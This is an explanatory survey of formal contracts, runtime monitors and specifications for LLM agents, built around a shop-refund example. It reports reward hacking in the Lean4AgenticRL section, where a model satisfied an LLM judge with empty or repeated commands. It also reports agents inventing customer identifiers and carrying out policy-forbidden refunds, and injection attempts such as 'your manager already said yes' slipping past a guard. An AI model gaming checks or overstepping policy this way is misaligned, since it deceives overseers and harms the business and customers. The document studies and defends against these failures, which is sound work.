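Here `s` is a step, Π is the set of facts before it, and Π′ is the set of facts after it. This means that if a step's preconditions are satisfied when a model starts it, the model *can* produce a result that satisfies the postconditions.

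Suppose this assumption holds, and Lean has verified that every precondition follows from the specified results of earlier steps. The first step then has what it needs and can produce its specified result, which gives the second step what it needs, and so on to the end. The proof therefore establishes that in at least one possible run, every step receives what it needs and produces its specified result. It doesn't establish that this run is likely, because even a model that calculates the right refund once in a thousand attempts satisfies the assumption.

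The Lean code states the assumption as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. As printed, the axiom is flawed because it implies that every contract can be satisfied, even one that promises an amount both above and below $100. No result can satisfy that contract, so the axiom leads to a contradiction, from which Lean can prove anything. The checker's error messages compare lists of missing and available predicates, so the flaw probably doesn't affect its ordinary verdicts. A shop would still want a separate check that its contracts don't contradict themselves.

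According to a comment in the same code, the axiom means that the model executes its instructions as specified. That is a claim about what the model *will* do, and it needs a different formula, in which *every* result the model might produce satisfies the postcondition. For a step such as judging a complaint, this is false of current models. The shop could get a partial guarantee by having software test each postcondition and stop the run when one fails. Every step that the run got past would then have satisfied its postcondition, but some runs would stop before finishing.

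Alternatively, the contract can include a probability. The framework behind *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* replaces the requirement that a contract always holds with a probabilistic one. A workflow that passes the check can still fail often, because small failure rates add up over steps just as they do over rules in a prompt. If twelve independent steps each succeed 97% of the time, all twelve succeed in only about 69% of runs (0.97¹²). For the whole workflow to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.6% of the time.

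Real steps aren't independent. If the same difficult conversations cause all the failures, up to 97% of runs could succeed. If every failure happens in a different run, only 64% would. The shop can't work out where it falls in this range by testing each step separately, so it also needs to measure complete runs.

Retries help a great deal if software can recognise a failed step. If each step could be retried once with the same chance of success, the chance that all twelve succeed would rise from 69% to about 99%. But some postconditions need a language model to judge them. In the Lean4Agent experiments, 158 of the 1,460 predicates across 12 workflows needed one.

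A model can learn to satisfy such a judge without doing the work. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) used step contracts to train programming agents, rewarding a model for fulfilling a stage's postcondition. Without a penalty for empty actions, the model learned to run commands that only print text or to repeat commands that change nothing, and the judge accepted them. Repeated commands became 67% more common than in the untrained model. Adding penalties computed by ordinary code almost eliminated this behaviour and raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 49.4% to 56.0%.

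### Do workflows that pass the check work better?

To test whether the Lean check predicts performance, the Lean4Agent team had Claude Opus 4.6 write 40 candidate workflows and their contracts. They discarded any that AgentSPEX's validator rejected. For each of two benchmarks, they randomly chose three workflows that passed the second layer and three that failed it. Five models ran each set of six on its benchmark, either 50 hard bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified or 100 questions from ELAIPBench, the test on AI papers. The table gives the average score of each group of three.

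| Model | Bug fixing: passed | Failed | Difference (95% interval) | AI papers: passed | Failed | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 50.0% | 12.7 (5.3 to 20.7) | 32.0% | 20.3% | 11.7 (5.0 to 18.7) |
| GLM-5 | 58.0% | 50.7% | 7.3 (0.7 to 14.0) | 37.3% | 25.0% | 12.3 (6.3 to 18.3) |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 61.3% | 46.0% | 15.3 (6.0 to 24.7) | 36.0% | 28.3% | 7.7 (1.3 to 14.0) |
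| Gemma-4-31B | 60.0% | 32.7% | 27.3 (18.7 to 36.0) | 35.7% | 27.3% | 8.3 (2.3 to 14.3) |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 49.3% | 38.0% | 11.3 (2.7 to 20.0) | 42.0% | 36.7% | 5.3 (−0.3 to 10.7) |
| Average | 58.3% | 43.5% | 14.8 (10.0 to 19.6) | 36.6% | 27.5% | 9.1 (5.7 to 13.1) |

(The paper prints GLM-5's difference on AI papers as 10.83 points, but its two scores give 12.33, and so does the overall average.)

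The workflows that passed the check did better with every model on both benchmarks, but the intervals make this look more certain than it is. They come from a paired bootstrap, which resamples the data at random 10,000 times to estimate how much the gap varies. Wang and colleagues don't mention resampling the workflows. If they resampled only the tasks, the intervals show how much the gap might vary for the same six workflows on different tasks. A developer wants to know whether the next workflow to pass the check will beat the next one to fail it, and each benchmark has only three workflows that passed and three that failed to answer that.

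Six workflows are too few to show much. Even if all three passing workflows scored higher than all three failing ones, a random split of the six would produce the same pattern one time in twenty. A single bad workflow could also account for the result. The average gap in bug fixing would be the same if two of the failing workflows did as well as the passing ones and the third scored 14%. Testing five models doesn't make the sample of workflows any larger, because every model used the same six.

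GPT-5.4 wrote a second batch of 40 workflows, for questions about AI papers, and 24 passed. The team again drew three from each group and ran them with GLM-5. The passing workflows scored 40.7% and the failing ones 29.0%. Passing workflows have now scored higher in three separate draws, which makes luck a less convincing explanation for the difference.

Apart from luck, the passing workflows may have done better because they were written more carefully overall, since nobody assigned workflows to pass or fail. The same model wrote each workflow and its contracts, and a draft that was careful about its variables may have been careful about everything else too. According to the paper, the passing bug-fixing workflows typically also had well-structured retry loops. GPT-5.5 rated the workflows without using Lean, and its ratings are mixed evidence for this explanation. On AI papers it rated the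 passing workflows 7, 6 and 2 and the failing ones 3, 2 and 2, so a language model's opinion would have been nearly as useful as the proof. On bug fixing it rated the passing workflows 2, 0 and 8 and the failing ones 4, 5 and 8, so whatever made the passing workflows better there wasn't obvious to a strong model reading them. The team also repaired two failing workflows and their scores rose, which is more direct evidence that the detected defects matter.

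In an ablation, the team removed the graph-level predicates from the check, and the number of ELAIPBench workflows that failed fell from 21 of 40 to 8. The other 13 had contracts that fitted together from step to step but broke a rule about the workflow as a whole, most often that it should reach a single unified judgement. A rule like this is expert advice on how to answer multiple-choice questions, so the better scores of passing workflows may show that the advice is good, more than that chaining contracts is useful. The ablation counted only changed verdicts, so it doesn't show whether those 13 workflows performed worse than others.

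A language model wrote the contracts, so Lean might also have been checking the wrong ones. The team checked all 1,460 predicates in the 12 tested workflows by hand and found 36 errors (2.5%), nearly all of them overly lenient conditions. Correcting them changed none of the verdicts for these 12 workflows. But in the later training study, where a model wrote new contracts for every problem, about 8% of predicate annotations were faulty.

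Even a faithful contract only translates the step's instructions. If the instructions in the shop's workflow are to refund the full price of any broken item, but company policy allows only half, the contract will specify a full refund and the proof will still succeed.

### Contracts on tools

A contract is easier to enforce on a tool than on a model's reasoning, since tool calls already pass through software. ToolGate, a system that Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, describe, keeps a record of trusted facts, each with a name, a value and a type. The model's choice of tool goes through these stages:

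1. Software finds tools that suit the current need and ranks them.
2. It removes every tool whose precondition the trusted facts don't satisfy.
3. It picks one of the remaining tools, favouring those ranked higher, and runs it.
4. It tests the result against the tool's postcondition. If the result passes, it joins the trusted facts and the model sees it. If not, software discards it.

ToolGate guarantees that only checked results enter the record. This guarantee does not depend on LLMExec, because it requires no prediction about the model. A checked result may still be wrong, for example if the order system returns a well-formed record of somebody else's order.

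Liu and colleagues tested the two checks separately on MCP-Universe, a benchmark built on real-world tools. The figures are average success rates over three kinds of task:

| Version | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| No contracts | 37.6% | 27.2% |
| Postconditions only | 52.5% | 34.5% |
| Preconditions only | 46.2% | 30.9% |
| Both | 57.0% | 38.0% |
| ToolChain*, the best earlier method | 51.5% | 34.2% |

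Unlike the Lean4Agent comparison, this one switches the contracts on and off in the same system, so it is better evidence that they cause the improvement. The lead over ToolChain* is less secure. The reported percentages fit 33 tasks on managing code repositories and 40 on financial analysis, in which case GPT-5.2's lead is two tasks in each. (The paper's conclusion also describes ToolGate as a way to evaluate when models should refuse to use a tool, which doesn't match the rest of the paper.)

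The checks rejected 29.4% of tool calls on this benchmark. Preconditions stopped 17.6%, about half of them because the model had invented a value or an entity. Postconditions rejected the results of another 11.8%, most often because the result was empty. Postconditions still mattered more to success, probably because a lookup with an invented order number tends to fail anyway, whereas a bad result that the agent accepts can cause errors in every later step.

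Discarding a result works well for lookups, but it could be dangerous for payments. If `issue_refund` pays out $64 and then returns a garbled receipt, the postcondition fails and the refund isn't added to the trusted facts, so the agent may well pay again. The shop would need a tool that refuses to pay the same refund twice, or a step that looks up the order after a receipt fails the check.

### Proving the code that guards a tool

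*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) applies proof to something smaller than a workflow, a function that decides whether an action is allowed. A user states a rule in English, and a language model turns it into a Python function, a contract for that function, and tests. If the rule is ambiguous, the user clarifies it, or the model uses the most likely reading if no user is available. A verifier called Nagini then tries to prove that the function fulfils its contract. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and revises the code.

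For the shop, the function could be:

```python
def allow_refund(amount, approved):
    return amount <= 100 or approved
```

A contract could, for example, require the function to return false whenever `amount` is above 100 and `approved` is false. The proof covers every possible amount, including those nobody thought to test. Because the function is ordinary code, it will behave as proved. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that a person still has to confirm that the generated contract expresses the intended rule.

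The larger gap is in the arguments `amount` and `approved`, which another language model call fills in at runtime from the agent's inputs and outputs. If a customer writes "your manager already said yes" and that model sets `approved` to true, the verified function allows the refund, as proved. The shop could close this gap by taking the approval from its own database.

Agent Security Bench tests agents against malicious instructions, such as ones hidden in a tool's output. On this benchmark, VeriGuard reduced the average success rate of attacks on a Gemini 2.5 Flash agent from 51.9% to zero. Asking a language model directly whether each action broke the rules also reduced it to zero, but the agent completed more of its tasks under attack with VeriGuard (63.3% compared with 40.2%).

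The proof may have had little to do with that advantage. Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, and attack success reached zero before they added formal verification. The share of tasks completed also depended heavily on how VeriGuard responded to a violation. The agent completed 38.1% of its tasks when VeriGuard only blocked the forbidden action, and 44.6% when it blocked only the offending tool call. The agent reached the 63.3% figure when VeriGuard also told it which rule it had broken and asked for a new plan. If the language-model guard simply blocked actions, letting it request a new plan too might have closed most of the gap.

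Formally verified code can also block actions that it should allow. On a test of whether web agents respect restrictions on particular users, VeriGuard with GPT-4o blocked 99% of forbidden actions, but about 9% of the actions it blocked were allowed under the rules.

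## What can be checked while the agent runs, and what does blocking cost?

A runtime monitor is software that checks a run against a rule as it happens. It allows or blocks each action after the model proposes it, so it needs no fixed workflow and no assumption about what the model will do. The shop's $100 limit is easy to check this way because the proposed call contains the actual amount. However, a monitor finds a mistake only when the agent is about to make it, often while a customer is waiting. The agent then has to find another way to finish the task, and results vary between experiments on how often it succeeds.

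### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer wants a $150 refund for a broken coffee machine, order 5203, and the rule is "no refund above $100 before approval". The monitor receives every tool call before the tool runs. For this rule, it keeps a list of unused staff approvals. When an event arrives, the monitor checks it against the rule and the list, then allows the action, blocks it or sends it to a person, and updates the list.

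| Event | Unused approvals | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|
| The model calls `look_up_order(5203)` | None | Allows it, because the rule doesn't cover lookups |
| The model calls `issue_refund(5203, 150)` | None | Holds back the call and asks a member of staff |
| Staff approve $150 for order 5203 | None | Adds the approval to the list and tells the model to try again |
| The model calls `issue_refund(5203, 180)` | $150 for order 5203 | Blocks it, because the amounts differ |
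| The model calls `issue_refund(5203, 150)` | $150 for order 5203 | Allows it and deletes the approval |
| The model calls `issue_refund(5203, 150)` again | None | Holds back the call and asks a member of staff |

If the monitor didn't delete the approval, the agent could pay $150 twice. The approval also has to come from the shop's own records, not from the conversation.

Without a monitor, the second call would probably succeed. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes this problem in τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline under a written policy. Some of its tools are designed to carry out any well-formed call, even one the policy forbids. A forbidden change therefore looks exactly like a permitted one, and no tool reports an error.

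### Triggers, checks and responses

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, proposed an early rule language for such monitors. (It is unrelated to Oracle's Agent Spec and to AgentSPEX.) The shop's rule would look like this:

```
rule @large_refund
trigger
    issue_refund
check
    amount_above_100
    !staff_approved
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The rule applies when the agent is about to call `issue_refund` and both conditions are true (`!` means "not"). The possible responses are to ask the user, have a language model reconsider, run a different action, or stop. Each condition names a Python function that somebody has to write, so the $100 figure is outside the rule. As with Oracle's confirmation flag, "the user" may be the customer.

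The results date from early 2025, when OpenAI's o1 was considered state of the art. Wang and colleagues gave a programming agent 750 risky instructions, 30 for each of 25 kinds of risk, and wrote rules from descriptions of those risks. In two categories, the agent's code never contained the intended flaw. In the others, the rules flagged 333 of the 364 programs that the agent tried to run (91%). Acting as the user, the researchers inspected the flagged programs and allowed 58 as harmless, so about one in six flags was a false alarm. For an agent controlling a robot arm, the rules eliminated hazardous actions in all ten categories tested, but the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking a rule's conditions took less than three milliseconds.

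Less specific rules can cause many more false alarms. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a test in which generic monitoring rules flagged 70% of successful attacks in one benchmark, but also 29% of its harmless runs. At those rates, if one in a hundred of the shop's conversations were an attack, only about one alarm in 42 would be real. A rule about amounts and approvals avoids these false alarms because software can check exactly whether it was broken.

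Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present a system called Agent-C, whose rules can state the amount directly:

```
before(
    issue_refund(order_id=o, amount=a), a > 100,
    f: staff_approval(order_id=o, amount=a),
    output(f) == "approved"
)
```

Under this rule, any refund above $100 needs an earlier `staff_approval` call that returned "approved" for the same order and amount. The approval stays valid after use, so the shop would need a second rule to prevent repeated refunds.

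A language model can also draft the rules, as in VeriGuard. *interwhen* (2026) applies the same idea to a written refund policy. The rules may have gaps, whoever writes them. *Tether* (2026) looks for gaps by having a language model either prove in Lean that no permitted run can violate a stated property or propose a permitted run that does. If the shop stated the property "refunds on one order never exceed $100 in total without approval", the search should find the two refunds of $75.

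### Rules that only the end of a run can decide

Some violations are certain as soon as they happen, while others depend on what the agent does next. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, call a rule enforceable during a run if some opening part of a run can break it for good:

```
there is an opening p such that, for every continuation e,
the run p + e breaks the rule
```

The shop's rules fall on both sides of this line:

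| Rule | When a violation is certain |
|---|---|
| No refund above $100 before approval | When the model proposes the payment |
| At most one refund per order | When the model proposes the second payment |
| Look up the order again within three steps of a refund | After three steps without a lookup |
| Pay every refund that staff have approved | When the run ends |
| Send a receipt after every refund | When the run ends |

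AgentLTL checks the last two kinds on the finished trace. A monitor can check them before the run ends by treating the agent's attempt to finish as another event. AgentSpec has an `agent_finish` trigger for this, which the shop could use to pay an approved refund that the agent had forgotten. Agent-C also records the end of a run as an event, and Kamath and colleagues prove that any run that ends normally has satisfied every rule. Runs that fail get a separate error ending.

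Agent-C can also detect conflicts between rules before they cause trouble. It translates the trace τ, including the proposed call, and the rules Ψ into logic. It then uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, to check whether τ ∧ Ψ can be true. If so, at least one continuation would satisfy every rule. Suppose the shop requires a receipt after every refund but forbids receipts on closed orders. If the agent proposes a refund on a closed order, a monitor that tracks each rule separately will allow it, and the agent will then be unable to send the receipt. The solver finds that no continuation works, so Agent-C blocks the refund. Elkoussy and Perez mention another system, by Winston, Winston and Just, that compiles written policies into checks for a solver.

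### Safe success with an exact monitor

A monitor that blocked everything would prevent every violation and be useless. The safe success rate measures the share of tasks that an agent completes both correctly and within the rules:

```
SSR = (1/n) × Σ successᵢ × (1 − violationᵢ)
```

Here `successᵢ` is 1 if the agent completed task i and 0 otherwise, and `violationᵢ` is 1 if it broke any rule on the way. Kamath and colleagues call this measure "utility". They tested Agent-C on τ-bench's 115 retail and 50 airline tasks:

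| Tasks | Model | Runs within the rules, no monitor | Safe success, no monitor | Safe success, AgentSpec | Safe success, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | Qwen3-8B | 23.5% | 11.3% | 29.4% | 42.1% |
| Retail | Qwen3-32B | 37.7% | 25.5% | 37.4% | 53.3% |
| Retail | GPT-5 | 91.9% | 71.0% | – | 73.6% |
| Retail | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 76.5% | – | 80.5% |
| Airline | Qwen3-8B | 34.7% | 12.0% | 26.7% | 39.3% |
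| Airline | Qwen3-32B | 35.3% | 17.3% | 38.7% | 35.8% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 71.3% | 38.0% | – | 42.8% |
| Airline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 42.0% | – | 43.5% |

With Agent-C, every run followed the rules, as the system guarantees if its rules express the policy correctly. Safe success also rose, especially for the small models. An agent that opens a customer's order before confirming their identity does not achieve safe success, even if it does everything else right, and a monitor can make it confirm the identity first.

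The gains are small for the stronger models. Claude's 1.5-point gain on the airline tasks is less than one task out of 50. Agent-C's designers wrote the AgentSpec rules used in the comparison, so a team more familiar with AgentSpec might have got better results from it.

The monitor made a bigger difference to the stronger models when customers were dishonest. Kamath and colleagues wrote 17 retail tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29% of runs without the monitor and in none with it. In one of the ordinary tasks, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account, and Claude tried to comply although its prompt forbade this.

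The monitor also takes time. With Qwen3-32B, the average ordinary task took 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 without.

### When following the procedure costs accuracy

AgentLTL's experiments measure how closely an agent follows a whole procedure, and their results are less encouraging. Elkoussy and Perez built 12 kinds of task from arithmetic tools with meaningless names. In one, the agent gets a list of numbers, sends each even number to `tool_b` and each odd one to `tool_c`, and adds up the results with `tool_d`. A program first solves each task in 2 to 50 tool calls, and its solution supplies the rules about which tools to call, how often, in what order and with what arguments. The compliance score is

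```
C = 1 − (total weight of broken rules) / (total weight of all rules)
```

Rules about the order and number of calls carry about 73% of the weight. In one example, the weights add up to 46.5, so a run that breaks only one call-count rule, with a weight of 3, scores 0.94. A shop shouldn't use such a score to decide whether an agent is safe, because a run with one unapproved $500 refund might also score 0.94.

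Seven models did 360 runs each in three settings. In the first, nothing intervened. In the second, "block-and-warn", the monitor blocked a call that broke a rule and returned a warning, but let the call through if the model immediately repeated it unchanged. In the third, "soft-block", the monitor ended the run after three violations of the same rule. Each cell gives the compliance score, then the share of correct answers.

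| Model | No enforcement | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.62, 33% | 0.72, 30% | 0.62, 28% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.79, 51% | 0.96, 91% | 0.88, 50% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.87, 43% | 0.83, 40% | 0.80, 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60, 56% | 0.87, 79% | 0.53, 33% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.91, 99% | 0.90, 84% | 0.94, 91% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.74, 94% | 0.82, 71% | 0.74, 64% |
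| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.83, 83% | 0.89, 77% | 0.72, 60% |

Block-and-warn improved compliance for five of the seven models. It raised accuracy by 1.9 points on average, but only because two models improved a lot. The other five became less accurate, although Elkoussy and Perez write that the setting helps most models on both measures. Soft-block reduced accuracy for all seven.

One possible reason is that blocking disrupted a method that worked. Without enforcement, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94% of tasks correctly but followed the rule on the overall order of calls only 15% of the time, so many of its departures from that order evidently did not harm the answer. Elkoussy and Perez say they have no principled account of when enforcement helps. This is another reason for the shop to enforce its rules at the point of payment and leave the rest to the model.

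The two large gains also call for some caution. Unlike a shop's rules, which don't contain the answer to a customer's problem, these rules come from a correct solution to the same task, so the monitor's warnings may have guided the models towards the answer.

### Training with the same rules

Elkoussy and Perez also used the compliance score to train a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They made 300 simpler tasks and had the model attempt each 16 times. Half of the reward came from the compliance score, a quarter from reaching the correct answer, and a quarter from similarity to the program's solution.

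On the full benchmark, accuracy rose from 13% to 57% and compliance from 0.56 to 0.78, while the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. Accuracy also rose from 8% to 46% on 39 tasks with procedures left out of the training, and from 23% to 62% on 39 tasks with unfamiliar tool names. But on one type of task with nested loops, the model went from six correct answers out of seven to one. Elkoussy and Perez compare the trained model only with the untrained one, so the results don't show how much the compliance score added to the other two rewards.

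### The verifier tax

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) is the most quoted evidence against blocking. It tested two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on the same 165 τ-bench tasks that Kamath and colleagues used. The basic agent called its tools directly. A second version added a planning step and a verifier, which could reject an action and give a reason. A third version also gave the verifier the policy's rules. Each model ran every task three times with each version, for a total of 2,970 conversations.

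The verifier was the same language model with a different prompt, not a formal monitor. After three rejections in a row, the last proposal went through anyway, though this happened in only 28 conversations. *PolicyGuide* also uses a model as verifier, and it comes with a warning that it is "a probabilistic aid for policy adherence, not a guarantee".

Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted 94% of GPT-OSS-20B's forbidden proposals on retail tasks. Yet in most settings, fewer than 5% of tasks ended both correctly and within the rules. It's tempting to conclude that blocking ruined the other 95%, but the results without a verifier rule that out:

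| Model and tasks | All successes, no verifier | All successes, verifier with policy | Safe successes, no verifier | Safe successes, verifier with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Before any blocking, these models completed few tasks and broke rules in nearly all of those they completed, so safe success was already close to zero. The verifier hardly changed the overall success rate.

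The main violation was inventing identifiers. When one customer hesitated to share personal details, the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and, according to the paper, gained access to an account that way. An audit script found invented or unsupported identifiers in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail conversations. The verifier was unlikely to stop this because it was prompted to approve every tool that searches for a customer. The 94% interception rate therefore can't include most of the violations found in the audit.

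As a remedy, Sah and colleagues propose a gate that rejects any identifier the agent hasn't retrieved with an earlier tool call. The shop's version would also have to accept order numbers that customers provide, or the first lookup could never happen. AgentLTL can express a similar rule for answers, and Elkoussy and Perez tried it on questions about where a function or class is defined in public Python projects. Qwen3.5-397B answered correctly in half of the runs, but in none of these had everything it named appeared in a file it had opened. It was presumably answering from memory. (A refusal always passes this rule, because it names nothing.)

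The "tax" in the paper's title is the extra computation. The full system used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process) as the basic agent. That total includes the planning step, so the verifier alone adds fewer tokens. An exact monitor such as AgentSpec's needs no model call to check its conditions.

Kamath and colleagues got far higher safe success rates than *The Verifier Tax* on the same tasks, even with the small Qwen3-8B. Their exact rules probably explain part of the difference. For example, one rule lets the agent open an order only if it has identified a customer and that customer owns the order, so an agent that invented a John Doe usually couldn't open one. But the studies also used different agents and simulated customers, and defined violations differently. Even without a monitor, Qwen3-8B had a safe success rate of 11% to 12% by Kamath and colleagues'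 count, higher than any result in *The Verifier Tax*.

### After a block

Sah and colleagues conclude that agents are bad at recovering from a block, but their breakdown makes the effect look smaller. In the two versions with a verifier, the agent succeeded in 18.7% of conversations that had a block but no tool error, compared with 21.3% of those that had neither. It succeeded in only 7.7% of those that had both. These figures include successes that broke rules, and the blocked conversations may have been harder to begin with.

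In one good recovery from the same study, a customer claimed to have booked a flight ten hours earlier and wanted a full refund. The agent was about to issue it, but the verifier flagged that the booking was more than a day old and therefore not refundable. The agent explained this to the customer, refused again when the customer insisted, and transferred the case to a person.

How the system responds to a violation can matter as much as the block itself, as it did in the VeriGuard tests. In AgentLTL's experiments, Gemma-4-31B answered 91% of tasks correctly when it could carry on after a warning, but 50% when repeated violations ended the run. Elkoussy and Perez also warn that stopping halfway through a transaction can do damage. For example, the shop might have cancelled an order and never refunded it.

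Agent-C has two ways to recover when a call breaks a rule. With closed models, it returns an error message and asks for another call. With models whose word probabilities it can access, it checks the call as the model writes it, goes back to the part that broke the rule, and has the model rewrite it with the same choice made less likely. For Qwen3-8B on retail tasks, safe success was 11.3% with no monitor, 36.5% with error messages and 42.1% with rewriting, so most of the gain came from blocking the call and asking again. Rewriting also saved computation, averaging 359 output tokens per model call instead of 600.

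A replacement call can satisfy the rules and still be wrong. If the monitor blocks a $150 refund, the model may propose $100 instead, which needs no approval but leaves the customer $50 short. *Soteria* (2026) tries to keep the agent on task by showing it the remaining steps and their conditions. After a block, the agent picks another action from this list. In the shop, the list would include asking staff for approval.

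### How reviewers rated the evidence

In August 2026, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues assessed this research in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, the review of 38 studies. They searched six databases in May 2026, removed duplicates, and screened 71 records by title and abstract and 47 in full. One reviewer did the screening, but three authors later independently screened the results of a repeated search and agreed closely (Fleiss' κ = 0.81, where 1 means perfect agreement). The team did not register the review in advance or keep the number of results from each database.

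They judged the risk of bias to be low in 6 studies, moderate in 14 and high in 12, and decided the question did not apply to the other 6. They rated the field's nine main claims with GRADE, a system from medicine for grading the certainty of evidence. They gave seven the lowest rating, "very low", which means that further studies are likely to produce very different figures. Each claim rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

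Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules, but note that its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. They call the verifier tax the most consequential finding in their collection, while acknowledging that it depends on a single study. They attribute the low rate of safe success to agents finding other unsafe routes after being blocked. The figures in *The Verifier Tax* don't support that explanation, because agents that ran without blocking did no better.

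## Do specifications make failures easier to find and repair?

A runtime monitor only catches mistakes that somebody has written a rule against. Suppose a customer reports that the kettle in order 4820 arrived broken, and the agent refunds both the kettle and a working toaster from the same order, paying $94 instead of $64. The monitor allows the payment because the agent looked up the order first and the amount is below $100. Somebody at the shop then has to notice the mistake, find the step that caused it, repair that step and confirm that the repair works. A specification can help at each of these stages, but hardly anyone has measured how much.

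### From a trace to a repair

Most runtimes record a trace of each run. For an agent with a free-text prompt, the trace is one long conversation. A workflow file lets the runtime attach every entry to a named step. In AgentSPEX, for example, step `3.2.1` is the first substep in the second round of operation 3. After each step, the runtime saves a checkpoint with the completed steps, the value of every variable and the state of the sandbox.

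| Stage | With an ordinary trace | What a specification can add |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | A customer complains, or somebody reads the conversation | Software can test the same named variable in thousands of runs |
| Locating | A developer reads from the top | The variables show what each step received and produced |
| Repairing | An edit to a long prompt may change any part of the agent's behaviour | The developer edits one step, and a file comparison shows exactly what changed |
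| Confirming | The developer repeats the whole run | The developer restarts from a checkpoint and repeats only the later steps |

In the shop's AgentSPEX workflow, the first operation finds the order number, the second looks up the order, and the third decides on the refund. The trace of the kettle case shows that the third operation received only `order_facts`. The developer hadn't passed on the customer's message, so the model had no information about which item was broken. A full trace of an ordinary agent would also contain this information, but the developer would have to find it in the prompts. Once the shop understands the mistake, it can search for other affected customers by listing the runs in which the refund equalled the full price of the order.

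Comparing versions of an agent's specification file is most useful when the agent worked last week and fails today. If the versions are identical, the cause must be elsewhere, such as a new model, a changed tool or chance. If they differ, developers can go back to the old one. Daunis reports that PayPal could do this without restarting the service when an agent misbehaved. The comparison misses anything stored outside the file, such as the agents' instructions in Microsoft's workflows.

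Noticing the mistake is harder. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents, who questioned the agents' summaries of their work and preferred records of what the agents had done. A correct final answer doesn't prove that every step went well either, and *MASIF* (2026) studies errors in successful runs as well as failed ones.

### Replaying part of a refund

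The developer can repair the kettle case by changing one instruction:

```diff
   - task:
-      instruction: "Decide what refund is due, given: {{order_facts}}"
+      instruction: "Decide what refund is due for the items reported
+        broken in this message: {{message}}. Order: {{order_facts}}"
       save_as: "decision"
```

Normally, testing this change would mean running the whole workflow again. The model might then extract a different order number, or the lookup might fail, and the developer couldn't tell what the new instruction had done. AgentSPEX offers selective replay instead:

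1. The runtime loads the first two operations from the recorded trace, so `order_id` and `order_facts` have the same values as in the failed run.
2. It runs the third operation live with the new instruction.
3. The developer checks whether `decision` is now $64.

Because everything before the third operation is fixed, any difference comes from the new instruction or from chance in that one step. The developer can repeat the step to tell these apart, and each repetition costs far less than a full run. (The repair has a price. The customer's claims, including "your manager already said yes", now reach the model that decides on the refund.)

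Replay has limits. A recorded lookup may be out of date by the time the developer uses it. If the fault is in the first operation, there is nothing earlier to reuse. If the live part includes `issue_refund`, the test will pay out real money unless the shop substitutes a dummy tool. Restoring the sandbox doesn't reverse a payment. Wang and colleagues describe selective replay but don't report how much time it saves.

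Developers can get similar features without a declarative workflow. Yan and colleagues built VibeTrace, which lets a user return to an earlier step of a coding agent's run, give a correction and continue from there. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) presents AGDebugger, with which developers can reset a conversation between agents and edit an earlier message. *AgentStepper* (2026) describes a debugger that pauses an agent before and after each model call and tool call. Its developers added it to three existing Python agents by changing about 40 lines in each. So replay depends mainly on whether the runtime saves its state, and a specification makes it easier to identify where each step begins and ends.

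### Where agents go wrong

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, the best-known list of agent failures. Six expert annotators helped develop the list from traces of seven multi-agent frameworks. According to *MASIF*, the analysis covers 1,642 traces. The 14 failure modes fall into three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and missing or faulty verification.

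*Maat* (2026) presents a system for checking agents' work against declared contracts. It matches some of these failure modes to checks that software could make. For example, a required field can reveal that one agent withheld information from another. The mapping is conceptual, and the paper does not measure detection rates. The table extends the idea to the shop.

| MAST failure mode | Example in the shop | Would a specification expose it? |
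|---|---|---|
| Step repetition | The agent pays the same refund twice | Yes, the same step appears twice in the trace |
| Information withholding | The support agent transfers a dispute without the order number | Yes, if the transfer has required fields |
| Premature termination | The conversation ends before the agent pays an approved refund | Yes, if the workflow requires the payment step |
| No or incomplete verification | The agent never checks the photo of the damage | Yes, if the workflow includes that check |
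| Mismatch between reasoning and action | The model decides on $64 but requests $94 | Yes, if the decision is a variable that software can compare with the request |
| Ignoring another agent's input | The billing agent rejects a dispute, but support pays anyway | Only if the rejection is a variable |
| Failure to ask for clarification | The order has two kettles and the agent guesses which one broke | Only if the workflow requires the item's number |
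| Incorrect verification | The agent accepts a photo of somebody else's kettle | No |

A specification exposes missing, repeated and inconsistent steps, but not bad judgement within a step. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that developers may be able to predict, from the specification alone, which failures in the MAST taxonomy a system is likely to have. The paper links three case studies to the taxonomy, which is too few to establish this.

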